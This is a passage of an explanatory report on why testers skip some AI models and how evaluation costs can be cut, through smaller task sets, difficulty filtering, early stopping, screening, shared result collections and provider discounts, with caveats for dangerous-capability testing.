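| Systems that cost $10,000 or more on ARC-AGI-3 | Spending limit |
| GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on METR's new tasks | Changes needed to the software for using tools |
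| 190 of 290 FrontierMath problems for DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unreliable API |
| Time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 | General statement about limited capacity |
| Older models that Epoch didn't rerun after changing its benchmarks | None |

Grok 4's missing estimate on METR's new tasks is also hard to explain. METR says some models lack estimates because they were no longer public and others because they had been far from the frontier, but Grok 4 was only six months old and had beaten o3 on the old tasks. METR's list of reasons is incomplete, so Grok 4's estimate may be missing for another reason.

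Shortages of money and staff time tend to produce opposite gaps in testing. The two gaps that testers attribute to cost involve the most expensive systems, while a shortage of staff time mostly excludes cheap or obscure models, because testers use the time they have on flagships. Neither shortage explains GPT-5.5's missing time horizon well. METR had paid for expensive runs of the model in its expenditure-horizon test, and a tester short of staff would normally test such a prominent model early.

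## Cheaper ways to test more models

Testers who can't afford to test every model in full can run fewer tasks, stop runs early, give the full test only to promising models, or reuse results that someone else has paid for. Researchers have measured the savings from most of these methods on benchmarks that many models have already completed. They hide part of the results, draw conclusions from the rest, and check those conclusions against the full results.

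### Fewer questions

The largest savings come from tests made of short questions. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) studied HELM, the Stanford suite that cost up to $10,926 per model. Using the published scores of 37 models on HELM's 16 main scenarios, the researchers ranked the models again on random samples of the questions. The ranking barely changed with a tenth of the questions, and the models still fell into the same small groups with one four-hundredth. A hundredfold cut would reduce the highest cost to about $109.

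Dropping whole scenarios worked much worse. In the simulations, a different but equally reasonable set of 16 scenarios would quite likely have produced a different ranking and a different winner. Testers who want to save money on such a suite should therefore keep every scenario and ask fewer questions in each.

Even with all the questions included, models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places. For models two places apart, a quarter of the questions was enough to keep the error rate below 5%. HELM's ranking also depended on which models were in it, because each model's score was the average share of the other models that it beat. The top two models, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, changed places depending on whether the list included a smaller Cohere model.

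Many tests of this kind are now so cheap that cutting their cost a hundredfold saves little money. Hugging Face estimates that the best methods cut the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5, and it knows of no general way to cut the cost of benchmarks such as MLE-Bench, where the agent has to train models.

### Tasks of middling difficulty

The figure for agents comes from Ndzomga, whose method has three steps. The tester first works out what share of earlier agents solved each task, then keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of them solved, and finally runs each new agent on those tasks and ranks it by its score on them. The reasoning comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams. If an agent has probability *p* of solving a task, the information that the result gives about its ability is:

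*information = p × (1 − p)*

This is highest when *p* is one half. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, can't tell them apart.

Ndzomga tested the method by choosing tasks without using results from the agent being ranked. Stricter tests held out every agent with a particular scaffold, or used only older agents' results to choose tasks for newer ones. The table shows the results for seven benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means the short and full versions put the agents in the same order.

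| Benchmark | Tasks in full | Tasks kept | Median saving per pass | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | – | 0.98 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | $70 | 0.95 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | $10 | 0.94 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | $39 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | $95 | 0.92 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | $189 | 0.92 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | $44 | 0.90 |

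For the six benchmarks with cost data, the median cost falls from about $723 to $276 per agent. These savings are estimates that assume every task in a benchmark costs the same. Randomly selecting the same number of tasks did almost as well as using the middle band of difficulty on some benchmarks, but on Online Mind2Web its correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 depending on which tasks were drawn. Choosing only the hardest tasks was the worst method because nearly every agent failed them. Its average correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.91 for the middle band.

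A new agent's result on the short version of a benchmark predicted its place in the ranking much better than it predicted its score on the full benchmark, especially when the agent used an unfamiliar scaffold. Ndzomga therefore advises testers to publish rankings from the short version, not raw scores. The short version of CORE-Bench Hard has 15 tasks, so each task is worth almost 7 percentage points.

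The method also requires five to ten agents to have completed the full benchmark before the tester can choose tasks, and about 15 before the choice is stable. It failed on SciCode, where only four of the 65 problems fell into the middle band.

A large jump in capability causes a different problem, because the tasks that the filter keeps can become too easy. Suppose a new flagship's odds of solving any task are 20 times those of a typical earlier agent. It would have about a 95% chance of solving a task that half of the earlier agents solved, so the result would give the tester little information. It would have about a 50% chance of solving a task that only 5% of them solved. The harder task provides about 5.5 times as much information about this model, but the filter has removed it. Ndzomga recommends a full run after such a jump, so the expensive new flagships are the models most likely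 to need the whole benchmark.

### How many tasks settle a comparison

A ranking can look stable overall while many comparisons between systems with similar scores remain in doubt. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) measures how much of a benchmark a tester must run to decide whether one system beats another. For each pair of systems with complete public results, Huang revealed the tasks in hundreds of random orders and applied a decision rule at each stage. The rule had three possible outcomes: the first system was better, it wasn't better, or the comparison was still undecided.

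The rule gave a result only if resampling the tasks seen so far rarely reversed it and those tasks covered each group, such as each software project, roughly in proportion. Huang considered a share of the benchmark large enough if the rule was wrong in no more than 5% of cases in either direction and left no more than 25% of comparisons without a result.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed to detect any lead | Lead of more than 5 points | Lead of more than 10 points |
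|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps through code) | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | more than 95% | 55% | 35% |

On SWE-bench Verified, running a quarter of the tasks kept wrong verdicts rare, but only because the rule left 94% of the comparisons undecided. Reporting only the low error rate would make the short test look far more useful than it was. The share of tasks needed also depends on the details of the rule. On SWE-bench Lite, the share needed to detect any lead fell to 75% when the requirement for covering each software project was loosened by one task.

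Huang's results are less encouraging than Ndzomga's because Huang used a stricter test. Ndzomga's rank correlation of 0.92 allows for many swaps between systems with neighbouring ranks, while Huang requires a separate verdict on each pair. Huang also drew tasks at random, so choosing them by difficulty might reduce the number needed. The τ-bench figures come from only four systems.

Running the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to cut costs. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 11.5% as much as the full set, but it never covered the three customer-service domains properly. It also led to the wrong verdict in four of the five cases where the first system was at least 5 points better.

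### Stopping a run early

These methods all reduce the number of tasks but not the cost of each one. Shi and colleagues' tool, EarlyEval, shortens the runs instead. They trained it on more than 21,000 completed runs with known outcomes. At every step of a new run, it computes several hundred numbers from the record so far, such as how often the agent has repeated an action, how long ago it last edited a file and whether a test has passed. Where the benchmark publishes a correct solution, EarlyEval also measures how closely the agent's work matches it.

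Two sets of decision trees then estimate the chances of success and failure. If either estimate passes a threshold chosen in advance, the software ends the run and records the prediction as the score. The trees take less than a millisecond per step, so prediction uses very little compute. Shi and colleagues tested the tool on one agent at a time, leaving that agent out of the training data. On Terminal-Bench, they also ran one test that left out every agent with the same model and another that left out every agent with the same scaffold.

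| Benchmark and test | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Output tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26% | 33% | 29% | 1.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar model | 0.90 | 25% | 43% | 28% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar scaffold | 0.85 | 18% | 29% | 17% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon (tool-use tasks) | 0.90 | 23% | 44% | 29% | 0.9 points |

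On SWE-bench Verified, the software stopped about 35% of runs early and correctly predicted the outcomes of 95% of those. If the token savings carried over to GPT-5.5's $760 pass, the tester would save roughly $220 to $250. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 removed 63% of the steps but raised the average error to 4.1 points.

Prompt caching reduces the savings from early stopping, because the input to a run's last steps is mostly text that the model has already processed, and caching lowers the price of that text. In the worked example of a 50-step agent run, stopping at step 25 would save 71% of the cost without caching and 60% with it.

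The software recognised failure much more reliably than success, and on Toolathlon it almost never predicted success at the chosen threshold, so it tends to lower the scores of strong agents. The three top-ranked agents in every row of the table lost points, up to 4.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 with the OpenHands scaffold on Terminal-Bench. Shi and colleagues recommend the tool for developers who test the same agent repeatedly, but say that scores meant for citation should still come from full runs. A run that stops halfway also gives reviewers less material to check for cheating.

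A tester could combine early stopping with a smaller set of tasks, but probably wouldn't get the full savings of both. Ndzomga's filter keeps the tasks whose outcomes are hardest to predict, and a predictor has the least basis for stopping runs on those tasks early.

### Screening before the full test

With screening, a tester gives every model a cheap test and runs the expensive one only on models that pass a threshold. Perlitz and colleagues built a version of this for HELM, called Flash-HELM. A new model starts with 20 examples, and the sample can grow to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set. After each stage, testing continues only if the model's rank, allowing for its margin of error, could be high enough for more precision to matter. For example, a model that ranks 30th after 20 examples, with a margin of error of six places, is 24th at best. Rough positions are enough below 20th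 place, so testing stops.

One method runs the full test suite on the top model, because its exact rank matters most. On seven newer models that Perlitz and colleagues had left out of their analysis, the method gave nearly the same ranks as the full suite with up to 200 times less computing. HELM's developers later added it to their software.

Suppose a tester wants to find which of 40 models can solve at least half of a 200-task agent benchmark that costs $5 per task to run. Five can solve exactly half of the tasks, and the other 35 can solve a fifth. Testing all 40 in full would cost $40,000. Screening each one on 20 randomly chosen tasks costs $4,000, and the full test then costs $1,000 for each model that passes. The table shows the effect of the pass mark.

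| Solved tasks needed to pass | Chance of missing a given strong model | Chance of missing at least one of the five | Models that go on to the full test | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 2% | 10% | 11.7 | $15,700 |
| 8 of 20 | 13% | 51% | 5.5 | $9,500 |
| 10 of 20 | 41% | 93% | 3.0 | $7,000 |

A pass mark of 10 out of 20, the natural choice for finding models that solve half the tasks, misses two of the five strong models on average. Lowering the mark to six still cuts the bill by more than half. Most of the added cost comes from testing weak models that passed the screen by chance.

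Real models don't fall into two groups, and those near the level of interest are the hardest to sort. Screening also works only if the cheap test predicts results on the expensive one. A model that is good at short questions but poor at long agent runs would pass the screening too easily, and one with the opposite strengths might never get the full test.

### Sharing results

Several groups often pay for the same evaluation. Hugging Face describes a developer paying for a large set of agent runs, an academic group paying to reproduce part of it, an auditor paying to test the model versions it cares about, and a journalist paying to check the leaderboard. Most of the models and benchmarks overlap, but each group usually publishes only a total score, so the next group can't reuse the individual results.

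Every Eval Ever, a project that the EvalEval Coalition launched in February 2026, gives evaluation results a common format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a record of who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, what settings they chose and what the score means. A second file can hold the model's answer to each task. The project's software converts output from common testing tools, including HELM, into this format. Contributors can also have a score appear on a model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*.

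By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning those evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agent benchmarks, reasoning models or repeated runs.

Not all of the collection is ready for reuse. In 98% of the rows, the model's host is missing or marked unknown. Meta's LLaMA 65B had two published scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, of 63.7 and 48.8 because the testing software differed. When Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks, most individual results matched, but one official set of results included empty answers that had scored zero, and another used different questions from the rerun. A group that reuses a score without these details may save money but end up with an inaccurate result.

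Messier, the collection that Krsteski and colleagues built, covers far fewer models and benchmarks but in more detail. It has 923,158 records from 745 agents on 30 benchmarks, including METR's task-by-task results on HCAST and RE-Bench. It also keeps the result of each check within a task, so teams can apply different rules for when a task counts as solved, such as requiring every check to pass, without running the agent again. The capability scores they calculated from these data had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's index, so a group without a testing budget can get a roughly similar ordering of models.

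Hugging Face argues that using each result from the most expensive benchmarks twice would save more than all the methods of shortening tests combined. Its own figures for agent benchmarks don't support this, because reuse would halve spending and Ndzomga's filter saves at least as much. The argument is stronger for PaperBench and MLE-Bench, which have no such method. Sharing results also helps testers save in other ways, since they need detailed results from earlier runs to pick tasks by difficulty or train a predictor.

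Sharing results doesn't help with new models, or any others, that nobody has paid to test. Excluding human comparison results, five companies made 23 of the 24 systems that appear most often in Every Eval Ever. Testers who keep their tasks secret may also be unable to publish their records without revealing the tasks.

### Discounts from providers

Prompt caching doesn't change what a test measures, so it is the easiest saving to accept. Epoch AI accounts for it in its token limits, and Artificial Analysis accounts for it in its cost figures.

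Several large developers also sell a batch service, usually at about half price, for requests that can wait up to a day. It suits question sets, where a tester can send thousands of independent requests at once. In an agent run, each step depends on the result of the one before, so a 50-step run sent through the batch service could take up to 50 days. None of the testers' agent-run costs cited here depend on a batch discount.

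### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Most of these methods are designed to preserve the ranking of models. Tests for dangerous capabilities are often meant to show whether a model can do a rare and difficult task at all, such as breaking into a well-defended network. The tasks that Ndzomga's filter removes may be the most important ones for those tests.

Dropping tasks that some models fail can remove tasks that another model can solve. Epoch's Erdős benchmark, which tests mathematics, has 68 conjectures, and four models solved none of them. A filter based on those four models would have dropped every conjecture, including the two that GPT-6 Astra solved.

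A random selection of tasks is less biased but can still miss a rare ability. Suppose only three of 100 tasks would reveal that a model has a dangerous ability. A tester who runs 40 of the tasks, chosen at random, has a 21% chance of missing all three.

Early stopping has a similar weakness, because the software learns to predict failure from earlier, weaker agents. In the Terminal-Bench test with an unfamiliar model, it stopped about 1,300 of 6,757 runs as failures, and about 140 of those would have succeeded. This lowers the average score by about two points. In a safety test, a wrongly stopped run could have been the only evidence that the model can do the task.

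A tester who only needs to know whether a model can do something can save money by stopping at the first confirmed success. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and the tester allows up to ten attempts, the test takes 3.2 attempts on average, and the chance of seeing no success is under 3%. The method saves nothing on a model that can't do the task, because the test uses all ten attempts, and safety tests are often meant to show that a model can't do something.

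Screening works better for safety testing if the cheap test covers skills that the dangerous task requires. A model that can't run basic commands on a computer is unlikely to complete a long cyberattack. But missing a dangerous model does more harm than paying for an unnecessary test, which is a reason to set a low pass mark, like the first one in the table.

Testers also have fewer shared results to reuse in cybersecurity. Messier has about 129,000 records for SWE-bench Verified but only about 100, from eight agents, for the cybersecurity tasks in CyBench. Publishing full records of successful attacks could help people carry them out, so testers have a reason to keep the most useful data private.

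### What stays expensive

Cheaper runs do little to reduce the staff time that each model needs, and they save no money for testers whose tokens are donated. In the earlier example, testing a flagship took $7,000 of tokens and $9,000 of staff time. Cutting the tokens by a factor of 2.7, the average in Ndzomga's study, lowers the total from $16,000 to about $11,600, so the same money covers about 1.4 times as many flagships. For the mid-price model, the total falls from $10,400 to about $9,500, enough for only 9% more models.

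Screening can save some staff time, because a model that fails the cheap test doesn't need the elicitation and review that the full test requires. But someone still has to set up every model for the screen. If they skip elicitation at that stage, a strong model with an unsuitable scaffold can look weak and never reach the full test.
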